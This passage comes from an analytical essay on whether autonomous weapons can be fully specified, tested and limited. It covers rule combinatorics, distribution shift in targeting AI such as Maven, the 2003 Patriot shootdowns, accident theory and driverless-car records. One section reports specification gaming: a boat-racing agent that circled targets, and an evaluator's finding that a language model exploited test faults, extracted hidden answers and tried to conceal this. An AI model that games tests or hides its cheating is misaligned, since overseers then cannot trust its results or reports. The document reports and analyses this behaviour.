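The number of clauses a specification needs can grow very quickly when conditions interact. If 20 yes-or-no conditions can affect a decision to attack, such as whether it is dark, whether a child is in view and whether the target is moving, they can combine in 2^20, or 1,048,576, ways. A lawyer who spent one minute on each combination would need almost two years of continuous work. At $50,000 per clause, covering every combination would cost about $52 billion.

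General rules avoid most of this work. A rule that the weapon must never fire when it detects a red cross settles 524,288 combinations, half the total. If each of the 20 conditions is a reason to hold fire, then 20 such rules settle everything, at a cost of $1 million, and the weapon may attack only when every answer is "no". The governor's prohibitions work this way. The cost rises again when designers want exceptions. They might let the weapon fire near a church if the enemy is shooting from it, but not if the shooting has stopped, unless the gunners are only reloading. So the cost depends less on the total number of combinations than on how many need a different answer from the one the simple rules give.

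Machine learning is another way to avoid listing every combination of conditions. In the simplest kind of trained model, each condition has a weight, and the weapon holds fire if the weights of the conditions present total more than a set limit. Twenty weights and a limit give an answer for all 1,048,576 combinations of twenty conditions. Such a model cannot represent every exception, because a condition has the same weight whatever else is true. For example, digging beside a road at night is suspicious, but much less so when the water supply is off. A neural network can learn such exceptions if its training examples include them.

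A training set of 10,000 examples would cover less than 1 per cent of the combinations, and the model's output for the rest would depend on their resemblance to those examples. This works well when similar situations call for similar decisions, but badly when one detail, such as a white flag, reverses the right decision, unless the training examples make the importance of that detail clear.

### Gaps that people fill

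Employers and workers manage with incomplete contracts because they don't rely on the written terms alone. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a robot that gets a reward for moving boxes across a room. A vase appears in its path, and the robot knocks it over because its reward function doesn't cover vases. A human worker whose contract also didn't cover vases would walk around it. She knows she might have to pay for the damage or lose her job, and she would feel bad about breaking it. Lawyers call unwritten obligations, such as avoiding the vase, implied terms.

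Military orders have implied terms too. A lieutenant ordered to clear a road by noon knows that he should not do it by shelling a refugee column, even if the order doesn't mention this. He has learned it from training, military law and the opinion of his comrades.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that writing all these norms into the machine is as impossible as writing a complete contract, because norms depend so much on context. Breaking the vase may be right if the boxes contain equipment that trauma patients urgently need, but it may not be if the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that a robust solution needs a machine that can consult outside norms, as a worker does when the vase appears.

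Two ways of dealing with gaps in contracts work less well for weapons. A court can decide what a contract should have specified about the hurricane and award damages, but it cannot undo an attack. The parties to a contract can also renegotiate. A weapon could similarly request new instructions from its operator, but only if it has a working data link and enough time. The Molniya drones over Zaporizhzhia had no antenna for this, so an operator could not fill gaps in their instructions during flight.

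### Examples and plain-language instructions

Designers can train a weapon on examples of lawful and unlawful attacks instead of defining "reasonable", but someone has to label the examples, and each label involves a judgment about what was reasonable. If the labels record what commanders approved, the school at Minab would be labeled a legitimate target. If lawyers review each case, the labels will be better, but the model will also learn the lawyers' biases, and where they disagree it may learn an inconsistent standard that none of them holds.

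Schieman considers the objection that commanders need weapons that comply with the law, whether or not the software contains legal rules. He has some sympathy with it, but he worries that a model trained on lawful behaviour would learn only something that closely resembles the ban on attacking civilians. Nobody can fully inspect what such a model has learned, so nobody could be confident that it had learned the right rule. He also thought that trained systems struggled to extend what they had learned to new tasks. Writing soon after the release of ChatGPT, he allowed that this might change, and current language models can handle a much wider range of tasks.

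If a trained system lacks a rule against attacking civilians, its designers can add an explicit ban on top of it, as in Arkin's design. Applying the ban requires identifying who is a civilian, and that identification would probably come from a trained classifier. If the classifier mistakes 1 civilian in 100 for a fighter, the ban will not protect that person, however absolute its wording. Soldiers who fully accept the ban have the same problem when they misidentify someone.

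A designer can tell a language model in plain language to take all reasonable precautions, without specifying a number of minutes, because the model has learned from text how people use the word "reasonable". It would probably also recommend walking around the vase. To that extent, the model has something like the implied terms that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield found missing from reward functions, so designers no longer have to write out every clause.

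A commander who tells a language model to act reasonably doesn't know which standard of reasonableness it will apply. Two officers who trained at the same academy may know fairly well what the other means by the word. The model learned the word from text by lawyers, novelists, journalists and people arguing online, and its interpretation may change if someone rephrases the order. The commander can find out how it interprets the word by testing it on many cases, which uses some of the money saved on drafting. If she then adds detailed guidance wherever she dislikes an answer, she is writing clauses again, though probably far fewer.

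### Goals met in letter only

A system can also meet the stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a boat-racing game that OpenAI used for training in 2016. OpenAI rewarded the software for scoring points, expecting this to make it race well. Instead, the software learned to score highly by circling a group of targets, and it never finished the race.

That program could not know what a race was for. Current models can read an explanation of a task's purpose, but the problem remains. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported in June that it had detected cheating at a higher rate in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited faults in the test software, extracted answers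 it was not supposed to see and tried to hide this.

The cheating also kept METR from reliably estimating the model's time horizon, which eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains as the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks and that it normally counts runs that break the rules as failures. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted those runs as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers neither figure reliable.

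OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post before publication, but a company has little reason to make its own model look worse. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, notes that OpenAI also acknowledges in its documentation that the model cheated on some tasks.

If the model did try to hide what it had done, vague instructions are unlikely to be the whole explanation. A system may understand what its users want and still act otherwise, perhaps because its training rewarded passing tests by any method the scoring failed to catch. Clearer instructions would not be enough to correct that. These were coding tests, so they can't be used to estimate how often a weapon would behave similarly, but they do weaken the hope that a machine that understands the purpose of an order will carry it out.

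People also exploit badly chosen measures. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite economists' examples of teachers who teach to the test when their pay depends on scores, and of mechanics who sell customers unnecessary repairs when they are paid per repair. The economists advise weakening the reward for what is easy to measure if it draws effort away from something important that is hard to measure. From the air, it is fairly easy to count destroyed vehicles but hard to count civilians in a cellar, so a developer who followed this advice would give a weapon less credit in training for each vehicle it destroyed, even if it then destroyed fewer of them.

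## The limits of foresight

Designers can fund the writing of rules for situations they foresee, but more funding won't produce rules for situations nobody has thought of. Step 3 of the argument against autonomous weapons covers both kinds of situation. Nobody can give an example of the second kind in advance, because they would already have thought of it. People can still estimate how often such situations will arise, and past accidents give some idea of what they are like.

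### Risk, uncertainty and unknown unknowns

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in 1921. A decision-maker faces risk when she knows what may happen and how likely it is. An army that has fired 50,000 shells of one type and counted 1,000 duds can expect about 1 in 50 to fail. A decision-maker faces uncertainty when she knows what may happen but not how likely it is. A planner can list the neighbouring states that might enter a war, but has no reliable frequency for any of them. An unknown unknown, a phrase that Donald Rumsfeld made famous as US defense secretary in 2002, is a situation that nobody has foreseen.

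Designers can include the dud rate in a calculation. Even if they don't know the odds of a neighbouring country entering the war, they can write a rule about aircraft with its markings. They can't write a specific rule for an unknown unknown, but a general precaution, such as holding fire by default, may still limit the harm.

Some situations surprise designers even though other people know about them, like the glare in Scherer's story about the sniper's nest. A designer who had interviewed soldiers from the area might have heard of it. Asking more people is cheaper than most ways of improving a weapon, but it cannot help with situations that nobody knows about.

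### Estimating how often something new turns up

While breaking German codes in the Second World War, Alan Turing worked out a way to estimate how often new types of case will appear, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a navy has logged N encounters at sea and sorted them into types, and n₁ of these types appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next encounter will be of a type not yet in the log is n₁/N. With 10,000 encounters and 120 types seen once, the estimate is 1.2 per cent, so the navy should expect about 12 of its next 1,000 encounters to be of a new type.

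This works because 120 of the 10,000 encounters in the log are of a type that appears only once. If one encounter were picked at random, there would be a 1.2 per cent chance that the other 9,999 didn't include its type. The same rate applies to the next encounter if it is like a random pick from the log.

When there are many rare types, more logging lowers the rate slowly. If the navy doubles its log to 20,000 encounters and now finds 200 types seen once, the estimate falls only to 1 per cent.

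The result depends on how the navy sorts its log. A clerk may record all fishing boats as one type, or may record a fishing boat towing another at night as a separate type. Finer sorting produces more types seen only once. A new type may also make no difference to the right decision. In the earlier example of a ship's crew facing an unidentified contact, engaging at once scored −12 and holding fire scored −16. Suppose that 1.2 per cent of contacts are of a new type, and that for half of these an attack scores 300 points lower than in the crew's table. The expected extra loss is 0.012 × 0.5 × 300 = 1.8, which is less than the gap of 4, so the crew should still engage. If 5 per cent of contacts were new, the extra loss would be 7.5 and the crew should hold fire.

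The estimate depends on encounters happening by chance, but an enemy who adapts chooses the next one. If he learns that the ship never fires at fishing boats, he has a reason to attack from one, even if such attacks were rare before. *Before applying AI to war, we’d better think about its limitations* (The Strategist, 2024) argues that a trained system may likewise learn in peacetime to look for a feature that the enemy discards after a few weeks of combat. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of a Ukrainian company that builds semi-autonomous drones, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets on his front because the enemy camouflages them.

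The navy could start a new log when war breaks out. If 30 types appear exactly once among the first 300 encounters, the estimated chance that the next encounter will be of a new type is 10 per cent, but this is reliable only if the enemy's behaviour doesn't change from one week to the next.

### Accuracy when conditions change

*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) describes the usual way to test a trained model: developers split a dataset at random, train the model on one part and test it on the other. The test images then come from the same places, seasons and cameras as the training images. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the model will work under distribution shift, when the conditions in use differ from those in the training data.

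The US Air Force ran into this problem with an experimental target-recognition program, as Major General Daniel Simpson described in 2021. The program first used data from a sensor searching at a slant for one surface-to-surface missile. It then had to find several missiles using data from a second sensor, which looked almost straight down. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* quotes Simpson as saying that the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time", while its confidence in its answers was 90 per cent. A commander who relied on that confidence would expect 10 wrong identifications in every 100 and would get about 75. Because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles changed together, the test could not show which change reduced accuracy the most.

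According to Kyiv Independent's summary of a comparison Bloomberg published in 2024, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven, the American targeting system, did so about 60 per cent of the time, falling to 30 per cent in snow. The summary gives no figure for soldiers in snow, so it doesn't show how much better they would do there. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Maven, told The Wire China that Maven's developers had trouble comparing algorithms with people, partly because they had no baseline for human performance.

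*Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that models' success rates dropped from 70 per cent in Afghanistan to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where the background was green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine, according to Manson, detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 per cent. The algorithms performed poorly in snow and could not distinguish working tanks from those with their turrets blown off, which are usually not worth attacking.

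Snow in Ukraine and green jungle in the Philippines are foreseeable conditions. The developers had started with drone video from places where American forces were fighting, mostly in the Middle East, because that was the video they could get. The failures in snow and jungle are evidence that preparing for foreseeable conditions is slow and expensive. They provide much less evidence about conditions that nobody could have foreseen.

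An unexpected event can also involve familiar objects. The same review describes an American drone strike in which an analyst spotted a shepherd walking into view just before launch. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to notice him, but when the developers later ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second. Nobody had predicted that a shepherd would appear at that moment, but the software had learned to detect people on foot. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, recounts a similar case from Maven's early use, when an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had missed. At the time, though, more than half of its detections were wrong.

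CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* states that Maven's performance has improved dramatically since exercises in 2023 and 2024. In those exercises, a targeting staff of about 20 people matched one of more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. This comparison measures how much work a staff can do, and recognition may not have improved as fast. Manson says the developers have demonstrated software that recognises a Chinese destroyer, but accuracy at sea is still lower than anyone would like. On a boat with one camera, a drop of spray on the lens can interrupt tracking.

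*What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) also found large drops in accuracy when it trained a detector on one collection of heat-camera images of drones and tested it on others. For one collection, 3 per cent of the detector's alarms were false when it had trained on images from that collection, and 76 per cent when it had trained on a different one. The detector also consistently mistook aircraft for drones, which would be dangerous in a weapon meant to shoot drones down. A less obvious cause of failure was that heat cameras automatically adjust their contrast as the scene changes. After an adjustment, the detector sometimes lost its target.

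Designers may foresee a change and still lack the images to train a system for it. Training a single Maven algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), a study of recognising camouflaged military vehicles, had only 24 training images for each of 15 vehicle types. The researchers found real images of camouflaged vehicles for only seven types. For camouflage that works against several kinds of sensor, they found just 69 images, covering four types. Image-editing software can add branches and netting to ordinary photographs, but only in forms that someone asks for or the software has learned.

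### The Patriot shootings

Contrast adjustment and drone detection can each work as designed but fail when combined. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a more complicated combination of parts led American Patriot air defence batteries to shoot down two friendly aircraft. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) reconstructs both shootdowns from a report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, and from work by Army researchers.

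On 24 March a Patriot battery's software identified a British Tornado jet as a missile that homes in on radars. An electronic system that lets friendly aircraft identify themselves should have corrected the mistake, but it did not work. The battery could fire only with a person's approval, and the operator accepted the software's identification and approved the launch. The Patriot missile killed the Tornado's crew.

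An Army investigation later criticised Patriot crews for "trusting the system without question". The problems with the identification system were also partly foreseeable. The Board found that it had performed poorly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

After the first shooting, commanders kept Patriots on standby so that they would not fire automatically. On 2 April a battery's software reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators thought the likely cause was electromagnetic interference, possibly from the Army's unusual arrangement of radars. The operator switched the battery from standby to ready to prepare for an attack, but either did not know or had forgotten that this would make it fire, because it was also in automatic firing mode. The interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet and killed the pilot. Army investigators never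 established why it flew towards the Hornet. The fighter may have been nearby when the interceptor began searching for a target.

Someone who reviewed each part separately might have found nothing alarming. Standby mode was a sensible precaution, and automatic fire is useful against ballistic missiles because they arrive very fast. The danger came from using both at once with an operator who did not understand how they interacted. The designers must have known what "ready" did in automatic mode, so even here someone knew part of what mattered.

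The Patriot's error rate depends on what it is measured against. The batteries fired in 11 engagements, and 2 of these, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties past 60 batteries, and the Board estimated that the batteries had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft. With 2 million opportunities, the error rate would be one in a million. The lower rate describes how reliably the system left friendly aircraft alone, but the higher one matters more to anyone deciding whether to trust it when it is about to fire. Both rates are compatible with step 4 of the argument, that a machine will sometimes leave out something that matters.

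Scharre notes that the Army has since corrected the problems behind the two shootings, in the system and in the training of its operators.

### Normal accidents and their critics

Scharre explains the shootings with normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed largely from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left one of their valves closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have warned the operators. A pressure-release valve then opened as designed but stuck open, and its indicator failed. All this took 13 seconds, but the operators didn't discover the closed valve for eight minutes or the open one for two hours and twenty minutes.

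Perrow argued that accidents are normal, meaning rare but inevitable, in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways nobody has mapped. Tight coupling means one failure causes the next before anyone can step in. Adding safety devices doesn't always help, since each device is another part that can fail or mislead. At Three Mile Island, the valves that did the damage both belonged to safety systems.

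Scharre applies this to autonomous weapons. People are good at improvising when something unexpected happens, but they need time, and removing the operator removes that flexibility. In war, an enemy also looks for interactions that the designers missed. Scharre adds that nobody can accurately predict the rate of such accidents.

He is also concerned about scale, because every copy of a weapon has the same flaws. Suppose 1,000 human crews meet a new situation, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of attacking wrongly. About 10 will, and almost certainly fewer than 30. If 1,000 weapons running identical software make the decision instead, and the software has a 1 per cent chance of handling the situation wrongly, there will probably be no wrongful attacks, but there is a 1 per cent chance of 1,000. The average is 10 in both cases, but an army might survive 10 mistakes in a day and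 not 1,000. The difference is smaller if the crews all trust the same software, as the Patriot crews did.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, challenged the theory in the 1980s by studying organisations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and tightly coupled but have few serious accidents. They attributed this record to constant training, overlapping checks, and rules that let even junior sailors stop flight operations when something looks wrong. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued in 2001 that Three Mile Island was not a normal accident in Perrow's sense and that management failures explain it better. A relief valve had stuck open at a similar plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, but the lesson had not reached the operators in Pennsylvania.

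The Tornado shooting fits Hopkins's account better than Perrow's, because exercises had repeatedly shown that the identification system was faulty. The Hornet shooting is closer to a normal accident, although better training might have prevented it too.

Anything with a fixed chance of happening is "inevitable over a long enough time", including a mistake by a tired soldier. So although the theory gives designers good reasons to avoid complexity and keep some slack, it cannot by itself show that machines have more accidents than people. Slack can also be dangerous. Montgomery (2019), in *Trust in the Machine*, imagines an American destroyer in the South China Sea whose captain has set its missile defences to wait for an operator's permission. When the alarm sounds, the crew has less than five seconds to respond, and the ship is lost.

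### Systems that detect the unfamiliar

Designers who can't predict a new situation may still be able to build a weapon that detects one and holds fire. The weapon's ordinary confidence score is an unreliable way to detect new situations, since the Air Force program reported 90 per cent confidence while it was mostly wrong. Researchers have therefore developed separate tools that compare incoming data with the training data.

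*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares several of these tools on images taken from above. Those that assess each image separately were fast but only modestly good at detecting a change. Those that assess a window of several images together generally worked better but took longer. A single white image might be a cloud or a faulty exposure, but 50 in a row suggest snow. At 25 images a second, a window of 50 takes two seconds to fill, and a drone flying at 40 metres a second travels 80 metres in that time. That delay would be acceptable for a drone on its way to an area, but perhaps not for one about to strike a house.

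A scene can look unfamiliar without calling for a different decision. A tank with a fresh coat of paint may look strange, but it is still a tank. A white flag on an ordinary street may signal surrender, but it changes only a small part of the image, so a tool that compares overall appearance may miss it.

A weapon that holds fire whenever something looks unfamiliar also lets the enemy protect targets easily by making them look unfamiliar. If Russian and Ukrainian drones worked this way, the residents of Zaporizhzhia who prop plastic sheeting around propane tanks would be safer, but so would a Russian fuel depot under the same sheeting. Commanders will be tempted to make the weapon hold fire less readily and accept more attacks in conditions where nobody has tested it.

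DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started a programme called SAIL-ON in 2019 to develop systems that detect and adapt to novelty. Its researchers used games and other artificial tasks whose rules or surroundings could change without warning. Some teams invented the changes and others built the systems, so the builders could not prepare for a particular surprise. This is a sensible way to test for unknown unknowns, because the changes only need to be ones the builders have not thought of. However, the tests can include only changes that somebody has thought of, and an enemy may think of different ones.

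### Learning after deployment

A model that nobody updates will become less accurate as the war changes. Colijn and Podar call this degradation, and one of their examples is an army that changes its uniforms. An obvious answer is to let the weapon keep learning from what it encounters.

In Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* (2026), Ayeza Areej points out that learning in use undermines certification, which shows that a system met certain requirements under stated conditions at one time. If the software changes after approval, the weapon in the field is no longer quite the one that was approved. Suppose testers find that a drone mistakes a bus for a troop carrier in 1 case in 500. After a month of updates from the front, the rate might be 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 50, and the original test can't show which.

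Areej adds that an enemy can manipulate what the weapon learns from. The enemy might park decoys where drones will find them, so that the software learns to associate the decoys' shape with military vehicles, and then move the decoys beside a hospital. Even without enemy interference, an update that teaches a neural network to recognise tanks in snow may make it worse at recognising them in sand. Neither of the 2026 cases that Areej discusses, the Zaporizhzhia strike and Kokhanovskyy's account of the quadcopters, involved software that learned in use.

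The American response in Ukraine avoided some of these dangers. People collected satellite images of Russian tanks, and the software suppliers retrained their algorithms on them. The detection scores began to recover, but Manson stresses that this took time, which a military may not have in the opening days of a war. If the weapon's software stays fixed between updates, engineers can test each version before release, but adapting to changes takes longer. For example, if the enemy changed its camouflage every six weeks, and collecting images, retraining and testing took four, the weapon would be up to date for only two weeks in six. Cutting the process to one week would raise this to five, but most of the time saved might come from reducing the testing.

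### Larger and more general models

Training on a much wider range of data might prepare weapons better for conditions their designers did not foresee. Some evidence for this comes from 2021, when OpenAI compared CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, with a conventional network trained on a standard collection of photographs. Both correctly labelled about 76 per cent of ordinary photographs. On sketches of the same kinds of object, the conventional network's accuracy fell to 25 per cent and CLIP's only to 60 per cent.

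Part of the reason may be that the internet is full of sketches, so they were less new to CLIP. If so, broad training helps mainly by reducing how much is unfamiliar to the model. This would still be valuable. A model trained on pictures of every climate would presumably not have failed in Ukraine because of snow, and most of the failures that journalists have described were of this foreseeable kind. Broad training would help less with a new type of decoy that had never been pictured online.

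Increasing a model's size alone is less promising. *SULAND v2* (2026), a test of software that finds small surface landmines in camera images, compared smaller and larger versions of several detectors. The detectors ranked differently in familiar and unfamiliar conditions, and the larger versions did not consistently keep more of their accuracy. A buyer who chose the detector that did best in familiar conditions might therefore get the wrong one for a new country. General-purpose models may behave differently from these specialised detectors.

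Language models could also help by flagging implausible detections. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven, told Manson that these models can take in thousands of detections and identify patterns across time, according to CSIS. If a detector suddenly reported 60 tanks in a suburb where it had never found one, a language model might suggest, even without a rule about suburbs, that the weather had changed or that the objects were decoys. But if it received only the detector's labels without the images, it would have little chance of catching a single bus labelled as a troop carrier.

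Testing whether a general model can handle novelty is hard because its training data may include almost anything published before its training ended. Testers could avoid this problem by using vehicles, decoys and camouflage that first appeared after that date. The war in Ukraine constantly produces new examples, so a military with access to them could repeat the test every few months and find out whether the newest models lose less accuracy than older ones.

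## Testing, cost and limits on use

Engineers who cannot list every situation in advance can still measure how often a weapon goes wrong and restrict where people use it. Testing can show how often a machine leaves out something that matters, and restrictions can make such omissions rarer. Neither refutes step 4 of the argument, that a machine will sometimes make them.

### How many clean trials are enough

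Suppose a weapon has the same probability p of attacking wrongly in every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a wrongful attack is (1 − p)^n. Testers commonly rule out any value of p that would give such a clean run a chance of less than 5 per cent, so the largest p not ruled out satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so this limit is about 3/n. After n clean trials, testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the probability of a wrongful attack is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

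To show that a weapon attacks wrongly less than once in 10,000 trials, testers need about 30,000 trials without a wrongful attack. If the weapon attacks wrongly once, they need about 47,000 trials in total. A weapon has to be much better than the standard to have a good chance of passing. One with a true rate of 1 in 100,000, ten times better than required, would still attack wrongly at least once in 30,000 trials about a quarter of the time.

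The rule assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use, that the weapon stays the same, and that testers notice every failure, none of which is safe to assume in a war. If testers run 1,000 trials at each of 30 sites, and the weapon's mistakes depend mostly on the site, the results are closer to 30 independent trials than to 30,000, and can only put the error rate below about 10 per cent. The old trials become less relevant if the enemy changes his camouflage (an example of distribution shift) or the software is updated. Staff on a test range know who is inside each building, but nobody may ever find out after a real strike, so even a long war may not produce the missing evidence.

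A long record without failures may also contain very little evidence about rare situations. Suppose enemy soldiers try to surrender in 1 mission out of 1,000. Then 30,000 random trials include about 30 surrenders, and even if the weapon handles all of them correctly, testers can conclude only that it mishandles fewer than about 1 in 10. They would learn more by staging 3,000 surrenders, which takes a tenth as many trials. If the weapon handled all of those correctly, they could conclude that it mishandles fewer than 1 in 1,000 surrenders, which is 1 in a million missions. To find situations that nobody has thought of staging, testers have to run trials in as many different places as they can and hope that such situations occur.

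### The record of driverless cars

A little over one person dies for every 100 million miles that Americans drive. By the rule of three, a fleet of driverless cars would have to cover about 250 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is lower.

Developers can learn something sooner by counting more common events. In 2025 researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, published a study of 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver. They estimated that the cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas. The distance was too short to establish much about deaths. Even if there had been none, the study could only have shown that the death rate was below about 5.3 per 100 million miles, which is more than four times the human rate. Waymo employs the researchers, but it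 has to report crashes to the federal regulator, so outsiders can check part of the data.

Nobody gave these cars a complete list of what can matter on a road, yet on this evidence they cause fewer serious injuries than people do. That counts against any general claim that a machine needs such a list to do better than a person.

The cars have also failed in situations that were easy to foresee. In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's cars were illegally passing stopped school buses. Waymo changed the software, but the district reported more cases afterwards, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across the city, and many of the cars stopped in the road and blocked traffic. Waymo said it had designed the cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way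 stop, but that they sometimes sent requests for confirmation to remote staff, who could not keep up.

The good safety record of driverless taxis is only partial evidence that autonomous weapons would perform well. The taxis cover the same streets every day, a crash usually leaves witnesses and an insurance claim, and police records provide a human crash rate for comparison. A weapon may fire only a few times before conditions change, the people it encounters may be trying to deceive it, and nobody has a comparable error rate for soldiers.

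Weapon designers can copy how Waymo expanded. It started its driverless service in the sunny suburbs of Phoenix, where the roads are wide, and didn't offer passengers driverless freeway trips until late 2025. By limiting the driving its cars did, Waymo could put them on the road without a specification for all driving.

### Shrinking the world

An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. Designers state these conditions and test the system within them. During use, the software or a crew monitors whether the conditions still hold, and if they don't, the system switches to a fallback that is supposed to be safe. Each condition reduces the range of situations the specification has to cover.

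How well this works depends on the setting. A ship's defence against missiles on the open sea and an armed ground robot in a city are close to opposite extremes:

| | Ship's missile defence, open sea | Armed ground robot, city |
|---|---|---|
| Others nearby | A few ships and aircraft, most of them visible on radar | Residents, medics and friendly troops, often within metres |
| Signs of a target | Speed, height and course, which few civilian craft could match | Weapons, clothing and behaviour, which fighters can hide |
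| Time to decide | Seconds | From a second to several hours |
| How long a check stays valid | Usually for the whole engagement | Perhaps until someone opens a door |
| Cost of holding fire | Possibly the ship and its crew | Usually a lost target, sometimes a squad left exposed |
| Testing | Target drones over an empty stretch of sea | Thousands of staged scenes with people in them |

Monitoring is also easier at sea. Instruments can measure the ship's position, the distance to the nearest air route and the state of the radar. For the robot in the city, a natural condition would be that there are no civilians within 50 metres. But to check this, the monitor would have to tell civilians from fighters, which is the difficult task that the condition was supposed to make unnecessary. A condition helps only if it is easier to check than the decision it protects. Engineers might meet this requirement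 in a tunnel they have searched and sealed, but they would struggle to do so on a street.

The ship can also leave its domain. If it sails into a strait full of fishing boats, with airliners overhead, the same software becomes more dangerous. Someone on board has to notice the change and switch the software out of automatic mode, but crews can misunderstand the modes, as the Patriot shootings of 2003 showed.

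### When stopping is not safe

When a driverless car meets something it can't handle, it can usually slow down, pull over and wait. This isn't always harmless, as the power cut in San Francisco showed, but it is a good fallback for most purposes.

A weapon may have no fallback that is safe for everyone. A fixed-wing drone could fly home, but an enemy who follows it may find the people who launched it. If it circles, it will run out of fuel. If it destroys itself in the air, fragments will land on whoever is below, and if it lands intact, a child may find a live warhead. A ground robot that stops in a street may block a retreat, or the enemy may capture it and its software.

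The right fallback can also change during a single flight. Over the sea, a drone can dive into the water. Over farmland, it could head for one of several empty fields that planners marked before launch, as long as nobody has started harvesting there since. In the last seconds over a city, breaking off an attack may be worse than continuing. Even if the Molniya drones over Zaporizhzhia had been able to abort, they would still have had to come down in or near a city with their warheads on board.

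Enemies can trigger a fallback on purpose. Protesters in San Francisco did this to driverless cars in 2023 by placing traffic cones on their bonnets, which made them stop. An army would do it on a much larger scale. If attack drones turned back whenever they lost satellite navigation, the other side could protect a city by jamming the signal. A commander might accept this weakness in drones sent to attack a fuel depot, since the result is a missed target, but could not accept a missile defence that an enemy could switch off in the same way.

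### Reliable for whom, and where

Wood (2024), in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, argues that a weapon has no single reliability score. Even a rifle's chance of jamming depends on the setting and the user. It may jam rarely in a laboratory, more often in a temperate forest, and more often still in a swamp or a sandy desert, and a sandstorm can change the rate within the hour. A trained marine lowers the rate by keeping sand out of the rifle and clearing out any that gets in. So Wood would ask whether a weapon is reliable for a given task in the hands of a given user, rather than whether it is reliable in general.

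Wood's best example is the anti-radiation missile, which generally locks on to the strongest radio source in its search area and cannot tell a military transmitter from a civilian one. If someone fires it where both are present and it hits the civilian one, Wood does not count this as unreliability, because the missile did what anyone who knew how it worked would have predicted. He places the fault with the person who used it there.

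This argument is convincing for a missile that follows one simple rule, but it is harder to apply to a trained network, whose users often can't predict which inputs it will get wrong. Wood answers a similar worry by pointing out that combat dogs and human soldiers are also opaque but can still be highly reliable. However, handlers get to know a dog over years, while a software update could change a weapon's behaviour overnight.

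Wood uses the argument to defend autonomous weapons against blanket objections, and it does count against the strong objection that militaries should never leave such decisions to machines. But it also makes testing more demanding. If reliability depends on the setting and the crew, covering ten settings and three levels of training means testing 30 combinations. At 30,000 clean trials each, that comes to 900,000 trials. Testers could pool some of the results if the settings turned out to be similar, but they would need tests to establish that. Wood also expects these weapons to increase the number of people needed. A single robotic rifleman would require at least a roboticist, a computer scientist and an armaments specialist to keep it working, and their competence would affect its reliability too.

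### What testing costs

If one staged trial, with vehicles, actors and a range crew, costs $5,000, then 30,000 trials cost $150 million. For an army buying 100,000 drones, testing would add $1,500 per drone, which seems manageable.

But a larger fleet also needs a lower failure rate. If each of the 100,000 drones flies one mission and 1 mission in 10,000 ends in a wrongful attack, the army should expect ten wrongful attacks. To bring the expected number below one, it needs a rate under 1 in 100,000, and showing this takes 300,000 trials without a wrongful attack. Those trials cost $1.5 billion, or $15,000 per drone. For a fleet of size N, the required rate is 1/N and the rule of three requires 3N trials, so the army needs three trials per drone whatever the fleet's size. Unlike adding a rule to a specification, proof at this standard does not get cheaper per weapon as the fleet grows. Three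 trials are a small expense for a $2 million missile but may cost far more than a cheap drone itself, so the producers of the cheapest weapons have the strongest incentive to skip them.

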